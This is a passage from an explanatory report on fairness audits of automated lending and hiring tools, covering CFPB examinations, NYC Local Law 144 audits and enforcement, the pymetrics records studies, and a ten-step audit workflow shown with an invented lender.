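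FinRegLab's tests showed that removing an input does not guarantee a smaller gap, so the annual testing may matter more than the bans. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the case as an example of states acting while federal enforcement shrinks. The state argued in part that disparate impact violates ECOA, a position that is harder to defend after the 2026 rule.

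### What federal examiners found

The CFPB can inspect lenders' models without their agreement. In January 2025, its *Supervisory Highlights* summarised recent examinations of credit card and car lenders. The report does not name or count the lenders, and it uses the plural "institutions" even where a finding may concern only one. Its findings are examiners' conclusions, presented without the lenders' replies or any court ruling.

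Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes than white applicants at the card lenders, and concluded that some of the scoring models contributed. They used free, publicly available software to search for alternatives, keeping the same type of algorithm and the same credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found versions that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully with comparable accuracy. The CFPB did not publish the size of the reductions or its definition of "comparable". Upstart and its monitor could not agree on that definition.

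Some of the car lenders' models had more than 1,000 inputs. The lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before using them, and kept any that seemed to improve accuracy without measuring the improvement. They documented no clear business reason for keeping some inputs that their own analysis had identified as the most predictive of protected characteristics.

Examiners also found that car lenders had not checked whether their methods of choosing reasons for adverse action notices gave accurate results, and told them to test those methods. The lenders changed their policies and sent in validation reports, which the CFPB was still reviewing when it published the summary.

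The summary came out on the last Friday before the change of administration, according to *The FinReg Frontier*, a podcast from the law firm Troutman. Its instructions to search for less discriminatory alternatives relied on the effects test that the 2026 rule removed, so lenders can no longer use them to predict what federal examiners will require. The finding on notices has a firmer basis because lenders must still give accurate reasons.

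Banks have another reason to understand their models, because their supervisors expect them to control the risk of losses from faulty ones. Under the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to check a model's underlying logic, monitor its performance, compare its predictions with results, and document it clearly enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it may fail. These expectations also covered models bought from outside suppliers, which matters for a bank that lends through a platform such as Upstart. The guidance did not prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method, and a model could satisfy it and still have a large disparate impact. Supervisors can replace such guidance without a change in the law, so an auditor should cite the version in force on the date of the review.

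### How far the cases represent other lenders

Upstart accepted a monitor after public criticism, Massachusetts had reasons to investigate Earnest, and the CFPB chose which lenders to examine. Because these lenders are not a random sample, their cases cannot show how common discrimination is in lending, or whether the average lender tests its models better or worse than these did.

The outside reviews suggest that fairer models of similar accuracy can exist for real lenders. The monitor found one at Upstart, and federal examiners found possible alternatives to most of the credit card models they reviewed. These findings are consistent with FinRegLab's results on credit bureau data. None of these reviewers published results from using an alternative model in practice, so the effect on actual defaults is unknown.

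The Upstart monitor and the parties proposed that other lenders publish loan-level data with borrowers' self-reported race and sex, as mortgage lenders already do. Such data for car loans, credit cards, student loans and personal loans would let researchers compare lenders without BISG, but they would still need access to a lender's model to explain any gap they found. The data would also miss people who never applied. Lenders increasingly aim their advertising at people likely to qualify, so a company can show equal approval rates because its marketing screened out many people it would have refused.

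## Published bias audits and vendor records in hiring

Outsiders examined the lenders' models by agreement or investigation, but in hiring, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a yearly audit of certain screening tools and publish a summary. In principle, any applicant can read the results. Researchers have also studied the records of one vendor, pymetrics, and can show what a published average leaves out.

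### What Local Law 144 requires

The city council passed the law in November 2021, and employers have had to follow it since July 2023. It covers software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. The rules published with *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) define "substantially assist" narrowly. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and a work sample 20 per cent, the second condition is not met, because the score and the interview count equally. It would be met with weights of 45, 35 and 20. A computer must also have determined at least some of the inputs or their weights, so the law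 does not cover a points card that a manager drew up by hand.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor must also state how many people the calculations exclude because their sex or race is unknown, and may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

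If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the share selected. This can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women. The published impact ratio would be 1.0, but the ratio of interview rates would be 0.25.

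Even the city's own worked example contains an error. In its table by race, employers selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, an impact ratio of 0.97. In its table by race and sex together, they selected 172 of 395, which would make the ratio 0.84. The first table has only 13 more Hispanic applicants but 32 more selections, so one of the tables must be wrong. The example also has a ratio of 0.79 for Native American women, based on 17 applicants. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

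Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must list the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, and let the applicant request another selection process or an accommodation. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe about $546,000.

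### What the law leaves out

The notice is the closest thing to an explanation that the law requires. Applicants learn in advance that the tool assesses, for example, "attention to detail", but not how it rated them or what lowered the rating. The auditor also does not have to work out how much each input contributes to a gap, so a summary may include a ratio of 0.70 with no indication of the cause.

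New York City's Local Law 144 does not require the auditor to check whether the tool predicts good work, which an employer would have to defend in a disparate impact case. The law also sets no pass mark, and the city's published guidance makes clear that employers need not act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, because Local Law 144 expressly preserves such claims.

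The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can meet every requirement without testing for bias by age or disability. Age bias is the main issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### The audits that employers published

The city keeps no public register, so researchers have had to search employers' websites. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, describes a 2024 study in which Lucas Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never covered by it, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

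For a 2025 study, Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had one. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The difference between these figures is not a rate of violation, because some of that software would fall outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

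Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96 per cent of the ratios in their reports were above 0.8, because those reports averaged about 30 ratios each. With so many comparisons, some between very small groups, a single low ratio is common and is weak evidence of a problem. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

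Missing data make the high ratios uncertain too. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown outnumbered the known. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

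If 50 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group are selected, and the selection rate in another group is 55 per cent, the reported ratio is 0.91. But if the group of 40 more applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.17. The low end assumes that all 40 belong to the first group and none were selected, and the high end that all 40 belong to it and all were selected. By the same calculation, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the published ratios.

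These limits are extreme because they assume that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and got the same decision. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. Employers could narrow the range further because they already know whom they selected. In the example, if 20 of the 40 unknown applicants were selected and the other group's rate stays at 55 per cent, the ratio must lie between 0.76 and 1.06.

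The law lets an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. If there are still too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use "test data", which is any data that did not come from real use. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another report's test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit measured how the tool treats applicants.

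Audits that combine several employers' records can leave it unclear how much data each employer contributed. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. The employers most likely shared one analysis. The law permits this, but an applicant to JetBlue cannot tell from the report how much of the data, if any, came from JetBlue.

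Despite these weaknesses, some companies made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

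### Inspection and enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

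The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly posted. The department had not used its own written procedure for investigations or asked the city's technology office for help. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, so the true number could be lower.

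The department was also unlikely to find the most serious violations in this sample, because it took the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a covered tool and published nothing would not have been on either list.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, check that audits are renewed each year, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement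 because they work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described enforcement as quiet in August 2026 and warned employers not to mistake that for low risk. The city has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the department early in 2026, and it has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's approach to AI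 emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is unclear whether any of this has led to a penalty under Local Law 144. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Connecticut borrowed from the New York law but left out the audit requirement. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and employees which tool they use, for what decision and with what personal data. Cunningham and Witt note that legislators dropped an earlier requirement to state the core reasons for an adverse decision. That requirement would have given rejected applicants a notice similar to the one credit applicants receive.

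### Three examinations of pymetrics

pymetrics screened applicants with online games. It had 16 of them, designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. To build a model for a client, the company collected game results from at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and trained the model to tell them apart from random people in its database. An applicant who scored above 0.5 was recommended. The company aimed to remove bias from each model before the client used it.

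Christo Wilson and colleagues published the first examination in 2021, with funding from pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company's training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Lewis Baker and Frida Polli co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the company's later analysis of its own results, so the examination was not fully independent. It was also limited to the training process, and a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and still produce a gap among later applicants, much as FinRegLab's lists of inputs became less reliable when the mix of applicants changed.

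The company's own researchers published the second examination in 2023, using results from real applicants. They combined all applications across jobs and employers and found that no difference between groups was large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under their agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not block publication. When they combined all the applications, they confirmed the company's result. The tools recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

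They then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the group's ratio to the most recommended group was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some significant differences by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the tests from the smallest probability to the largest and compares the *k*-th of *m* tests with a stricter limit:

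$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

With 772 tests, the tenth smallest probability must be below 0.00065 instead of 0.05. The correction takes the tests in order from the smallest probability and accepts all of them up to the last one that meets its limit. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted tests to 5 per cent.

| | Recommended, all positions combined | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
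|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 10.6 per cent represents 82 of the 772 positions with enough information on race, not a share of all 1,746 positions. Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to these 82 positions, 25.9 per cent of all their applications. If the tools had recommended them as often as the most recommended group, 11,513 more of these applications would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, rounds the 25.9 per cent to 26 and describes it as a share of Black applicants rather than of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was higher, at 30.7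 per cent.

The test detects gaps slightly too often because it compares each group with the group that had the highest rate for that position. Choosing that group after seeing the results makes chance differences larger. This matters little for positions with thousands of applicants, and fewer than a quarter of the positions accounted for 80 per cent of the affected applications.

### How combining jobs hides a disparity

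Two invented jobs show how the company and the later researchers could both be right:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.33 |
| Second job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a statistically significant gap (*z* = 3.1), but the gaps cancel out when the jobs are combined. A Black applicant rejected for the second job doesn't benefit from the preference for Black applicants in the first, particularly if the jobs are at different companies. Combining jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither, as in the earlier example of an employer that selected men and women equally for each of two jobs.

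Applying an explanation method to the combined results would not help, because the total gap to divide among the inputs would be zero. In the pymetrics data, it would also mix together hundreds of models that weighted the games differently. An auditor needs to find the gap at a position first and then explain the model used there.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines call for results by job, since they exist to identify discrimination by a single employer, and recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. The city's worked example merges applicants to several employers in one table, and its guidance does not address how this differs from reporting by job. Merging's one advantage is that it can include jobs too small to test alone, such as one with 25 applicants. But the average position in the pymetrics data had about 2,400 applicants, so an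 auditor could have tested many positions separately. Even grouping by occupation hid most of the gaps. In computing and mathematical jobs, 16.7 per cent of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants after correction, although the occupation's overall ratio was 0.81.

The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor, whose games differ from résumé screening, including screening by language models. Race is missing for about 60 per cent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect the data to undercount affected people and positions as a result, which is reasonable for the totals. At any one position, though, the true ratio could be higher or lower than the measured one, depending on which applicants chose not to give their race. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so a position that fails the US test was not necessarily subject to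 US law.

The records show recommendations but not who was hired. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to review those applications by hand. This assumption is plausible, but some clients divided the scores into three or five bands, and the researchers could not see how recruiters used them.

They also had no information on job performance, so they could not judge whether the models chose good workers or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. The models favored applicants who played the games like a client's current staff, but such people may not do the job better. Nobody has published an analysis of which game results produced the gaps at the 82 positions, although anyone with the models and the applicants' data could attempt one.

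### Repeated rejection across employers

When many employers use the same vendor, they may all reject the same person. At pymetrics, an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, and the company reused them for each new application. One poor performance could therefore affect a person's applications for nearly a year. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, though few people applied to two companies that used the same model.

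Ten per cent of the people who applied to four positions received no recommendation, compared with 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. The second figure is less reliable than it appears, because only 522 people made exactly ten applications, and 4 per cent of them is about 21 people.

To judge whether these rates are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often rejections would coincide if each position's decision were unrelated to the others. If position *j* recommends a share *s*ⱼ of its applicants, the chance of failing at all *k* positions is

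$$P(\text{no recommendation})=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If three positions reject 30, 40 and 50 per cent of applicants and the decisions are independent, the chance that someone who applies to all three is rejected each time is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 per cent. The actual rate of rejection from every position was higher than this calculation predicted, however many positions people applied to.

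Some excess is likely even without a shared vendor. If ten employers independently look for the same skill, all ten will reject an applicant who lacks it. The formula doesn't account for this because it gives every applicant to a position the same chance of rejection. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality and that this affects the finding.

For comparison, they use an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere in that experiment closely matched the formula. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be about equally attractive, so employers had little basis for favoring the same applicants. The match shows that the formula works when applicants are alike, but not how often separate employers would reject the same real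 people. How much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor therefore remains unknown.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. The company could produce results for 939 people, and at least 52 models recommended each of them, though not necessarily for jobs that suited them. When the researchers limited each person to models linked to their own by shared applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

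Audits under Local Law 144 would not detect that the same people are rejected everywhere, because the published tables count applications by group and do not link one person's applications across employers. Discrimination law may not cover this pattern either, since the people affected need not share a protected characteristic. Only the vendor has records that link these applications. pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

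## A workflow for a fairness audit

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing impact ratios. An audit that has to stand up in a legal dispute must also establish what produced a gap between groups, whether the company can justify it and whether a better model was available. The ten steps below are ordered so that the auditor rules out counting mistakes and confirms which model the company is running before trying to explain the gap or the model.

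| Step | Input | Test | Record | Stop or redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision and the legal claims | Products, places, dates, decision rules | Which law applied to each decision on its date? | Dated audit plan | Nobody can say who or what decides: stop |
| 2. Secure access and independence | Contract, model, data | Can the auditor choose the cases and publish a bad result? | Access, fees, other ties | The company controls the cases or conclusions: withdraw |
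| 3. Check the calculation | Specification, live software, past cases | Recalculate past scores and list the inputs | Every mismatch and the people it affected | Decisions change: correct the software first |
| 4. Measure disparities | Decisions and group membership for each job or product | Impact ratio, interval, significance test | Counts, missing data, all results | Interval too wide: get more data. Material gap ruled out: go to step 8 |
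| 5. Locate the drivers | Model, applicants' data, training data | Two explanation methods, several reference points, retraining without the input | Every ranking, including conflicts | Methods still conflict: name no single driver |
| 6. Test validity and justification | Later outcomes, design documents | Does each driver help predict a lawful aim? | Gain in accuracy and its uncertainty | No measurable gain: search without that input |
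| 7. Search for alternatives | Training data, accuracy limit from step 1 | Compare many models, then test the best on unused cases | Every model tried and why the search ended | Acceptable alternative: adopt it, or record who refused and why |
| 8. Check individual reasons | Sample of notices | Recalculate the reasons and compare the wording | Error rate and causes | Systematic error: correct it before sending more |
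| 9. Report | All records | Could another auditor repeat the work? | Findings, limits, refused requests | A claim goes beyond its test: delete it |
| 10. Repeat | Log of changes and complaints | Rerun the steps that the change affects | Version history | New model, threshold, applicant mix or law: return to step 1 |

The order of the steps is a practical judgment, but direct evidence supports several of them. OxRec's swapped formulas support step 3, the pymetrics records support measuring each job separately in step 4, and FinRegLab's tests support retraining in steps 5 and 7.

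### Value judgments to settle first

In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) separate choices about values from calculations. Their protocol covers decisions about people in different places, such as lending across a city. Before looking at the outcomes, a regulator, advised by experts and the people affected, declares which applicants count as comparable and how much regional variation a fair system may show. The auditor judges the outcomes only after these choices are declared.

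The protocol was tested on simulated cities of 800 residents, where it was known whether the system was fair. The audit should have raised false alarms in 5 per cent of fair cities, but it did so in 15.9 per cent when its definition of a fair system did not allow for legitimate regional differences. Using a pass mark taken from cities without such differences raised the rate to as much as 21.0 per cent. Recalculating the pass mark for each city lowered it to between 3.4 and 6.2 per cent.

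The protocol is better at avoiding false alarms than at finding unfair systems. Its realistic version detected only 22.4 per cent of unfair cities, so a city that passes may well be unfair. The results also don't show that the four-fifths rule misleads in the same way. Jafta and colleagues' measure gives weight to pairs of similar people in which the one from the area with more minority residents did worse. Chance alone produces such pairs, and it produces more of them in some cities than in others. The four-fifths rule uses the impact ratio, which is 1 in any city where selection rates are equal.

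Other audits can still use the plan, dated in advance, which stops an auditor from choosing a standard after seeing which one gives the desired verdict. The plan sets the comparison pool, the smallest gap worth pursuing, the aims that can justify a gap and how much accuracy the company would give up. These are judgments, so the report should show whether a slightly different choice would have changed the result. The recalculations, counts, retraining and comparisons with later outcomes rest on evidence.

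### The plan and the auditor (steps 1 and 2)

Alder, an invented online lender, offers small loans and debt-consolidation loans in Massachusetts. From August to October 2026 it decided 17,000 applications, 9,000 for small loans and 8,000 for consolidation loans. One model with 60 inputs predicts each applicant's risk of default, and each product has its own threshold.

All these decisions came after the amended Regulation B took effect in July. The plan therefore lists disparate treatment and inaccurate notices as federal claims, and disparate impact as a claim under state law and, less certainly, under ECOA itself. It treats the two products as separate decisions and requires further work when an impact ratio is below 0.90. Only repayment can justify a gap, because creditworthiness is the only business aim that courts have accepted for this purpose, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*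 (2025). Alder normally retrains its model when AUC, its measure of ranking accuracy, falls by 0.005, so the plan accepts a fairer model if its AUC is lower by no more than that.

Alder pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please Alder. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, list such financial ties among the known problems of AI audits. Contract terms can weaken this incentive. Alder and a consumer group choose the auditor together, and Alder pays a fixed fee before the work begins. The auditor picks the cases, may publish unfavourable findings and must disclose any other work for Alder. A regulator could go further by collecting fees from all lenders and assigning the auditors itself. These precautions are sensible, but no experiment described here or in the audits above has measured how well they work.

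Trade secrecy doesn't have to prevent any of this. The auditor can work on Alder's computers and publish the results without revealing the formula. Those results should include the impact ratios, which Upstart's public reports left out.

In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues advise internal auditors to check whether a system has usable explanations and, if nobody else has tested the system, to consider adding an explanation tool themselves. In a small company this may be the only option, but an outside expert should test the tool, because otherwise the auditor relies on one that nobody independent has checked.

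### The calculation and the gap (steps 3 and 4)

The auditor recalculates all 17,000 scores from Alder's written specification. The consolidation scores match. In 340 small-loan applications, the time at the current address is blank, and the live software enters zero years instead of the typical value the specification requires. Correcting this would turn 60 refusals into approvals, so Alder repairs the software and reconsiders those applications. The auditor also confirms that the live model uses neither race nor postcode.

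Damen and colleagues also distinguish between a system's design and its operation, but they focus on explanations, oversight and records. They give no procedure for measuring gaps between groups or searching for a fairer model. An auditor who followed only their guidance could document Alder's model thoroughly and still miss the disparity.

Alder does not know its applicants' race. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people in and around US lending, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, for *The Fair Lending Model*. They report that lenders have little incentive to ask applicants their race, even where the law allows it, because regulators have accepted estimates. With its lawyers' approval, Alder sends applicants a voluntary survey about their race after deciding their applications, and 40 per cent reply. In this example, every applicant is either Black or white.

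| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Impact ratio (95% interval) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 936 of 1,200 (78%) | 1,920 of 2,400 (80%) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.01) | 1.4 |
| Consolidation loans | 432 of 800 (54%) | 1,728 of 2,400 (72%) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.80) | 9.4 |
| Combined | 1,368 of 2,000 (68%) | 3,648 of 4,800 (76%) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) | 6.5 |

The combined ratio would not have triggered further work. The intervals come from each group's approval rate, *p*, and the number approved, *s*:

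$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}\times\exp\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{s_1}+\frac{1-p_2}{s_2}}\right)$$

For auditors with many groups to check, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose another test. It measures how far the auditor would have to move applicants' weights away from equal shares to make a gap disappear:

$$\ell=\min_{p}\Bigl[-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(n p_i)\Bigr]\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i p_i=1,\quad \sum_i p_i g_i=0$$

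Here *n* is the number of applicants and *pᵢ* is the weight of applicant *i*. For a member of the group, *gᵢ* is the decision (1 or 0) minus the overall approval rate; it is zero for everyone else. If the group's approval rate equals the overall rate, equal weights satisfy the conditions and *ℓ* is zero. For a single group, a value of *ℓ* above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

In simulations with two groups and 2,000 records, the method's 95 per cent confidence regions contained the true values 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 per cent for the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. With ten groups, a simplified version took about a second instead of 23 minutes, but its regions contained the true values less often than the bootstrap's (91.3 against 93.3 per cent).

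Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the test fails to find a gap, which is too generous. If only 64 people had answered Alder's survey, and the lender had approved 9 of 16 Black and 35 of 48 white applicants, the ratio would be 0.77. The usual test would find no significant gap (*z* = 1.2), so the lender would still get a certificate. To get one, a lender should have to rule out a gap larger than the plan allows. Alder's small loans meet that standard because the whole interval is above 0.90. Tang and colleagues' method can apply the same standard if the auditor starts by assuming that the gap exceeds a set tolerance.

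They also use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit false alarms across groups. Their proof covers groups that do not overlap, but audits often test overlapping groups, such as women, Black applicants and Black women.

### Drivers and justification (steps 5 and 6)

Before explaining the 18-point gap in consolidation loans, the auditor sets aside a random half of the respondents for a final test. For simplicity, we assume both halves have the same approval rates. On the working half, the auditor calculates SHAP values for the approve-or-refuse decision against two reference populations. The auditor then reweights applicants to equalise one input between the groups, a method similar to FinRegLab's. Finally, the auditor retrains the model without each leading input, resetting the threshold to approve the same number of people.

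| Input | SHAP, against all applicants | SHAP, against those who just passed | Reduction after reweighting | Reduction after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-company loans | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Credit utilisation | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other 57 inputs | 3 | 3 | | |

All figures are percentage points, and each SHAP column adds up to 18. The number of finance-company loans ranks first or ties for first in every column. The figure for length of credit history ranges from 0 to 6 points.

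When methods disagree like this, the auditor should first check their settings, such as whether a tool ignores the direction of an effect, and then group overlapping inputs. After that, retraining with several random seeds shows whether the ranking changes by chance. In Alder's case, removing credit history has no effect because the model uses the age of the oldest account instead. Removing both inputs closes 1 point of the gap. This still conflicts with SHAP's 6 points, so the auditor reports the range and does not call credit history a driver.

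Auditors can also change an input in the live model to test whether the model that made the decisions uses it. This test matters for claims about those decisions, whereas retraining without the input matters for a remedy because it shows whether the gap would remain.

Damen and colleagues warn that LIME's random sampling makes its results unstable. They rank 11 methods by ease of use, clarity and computing effort, but not by how often each method is right. Controlled tests such as FinRegLab's are a better basis for choosing a method.

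For step 6, the auditor tests the model on earlier loans with known outcomes, where its AUC is 0.780. Removing the input for finance-company loans lowers AUC to 0.778, but the 95 per cent interval for the drop is −0.001 to 0.005, so the input may add nothing. Removing credit utilisation lowers AUC to 0.759, so Alder has good evidence for using that input. The auditor also searches design documents and internal messages for signs that anyone chose an input to disadvantage a group, and finds none.

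A justification needs a sensible comparison. One lender in Black and colleagues' interviews compares the default rates that its model predicts for each group with the group's past rates, and treats a match as a business justification. A match doesn't show whether another model could predict as well with a smaller gap. Damen and colleagues demonstrate SHAP and LIME on a credit model that classified 74 per cent of 200 test loans correctly. But 165 of the 200 borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time. The model might still be worth using, because a missed default usually costs more than a lost customer, but neither SHAP nor LIME would show an auditor that approving everyone is more accurate.

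*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* uses a profit-based test that the economist Gary Becker first proposed. If a lender earns more on loans to one group, it may have held that group to a higher standard. Alder's auditor uses defaults near the threshold as a rough substitute for profit. Among earlier borrowers who reported their race, 16 of 200 Black borrowers (8 per cent) and 54 of 600 white borrowers (9 per cent) defaulted. Chance could easily produce that difference, so this test is inconclusive.

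### The search for a fairer model (step 7)

When Black and colleagues asked interviewees about alternative models, most described removing one input at a time and retraining. For Alder, removing finance-company loans as an input narrows the gap from 18 points to 13. Several interviewees considered this one-at-a-time method outdated for complex models. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

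Other lenders accept no loss of performance to reduce a disparity. One interviewee asked why a lender would refuse such a loss when it lets a model deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it. Alder's plan avoids this inconsistency by using the same limit in both cases, though a court that allows no loss of performance could reject the plan.

Alder's search draws models at random from a range that the plan sets out. The models use different selections of the remaining 59 inputs and different settings, and each is either a logistic regression or based on decision trees. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing model families as well as variants within one family. The training never uses race. The auditor uses it only to measure the gaps of finished models. One interviewee's legal department had approved this type of search. Alder's developers do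 not run these measurements. Another interviewee's employer limits how often developers can run a bias test, because enough results could indirectly reveal applicants' race.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for deciding when to stop. Suppose a lender has tested *t* models that meet its accuracy limit, and the smallest gap so far is *u*. With 95 per cent confidence throughout the search, the expected gain from one more model is at most

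$$u\left[1-\left(\frac{t-1}{0.05}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\right]$$

The part in brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best one so far. Multiplying it by *u* assumes that a better model would remove the entire remaining gap, which makes the rule cautious. Alder's smallest gap is 9 points. After 140 models, the product drops just below half a point, so the plan ends the search there.

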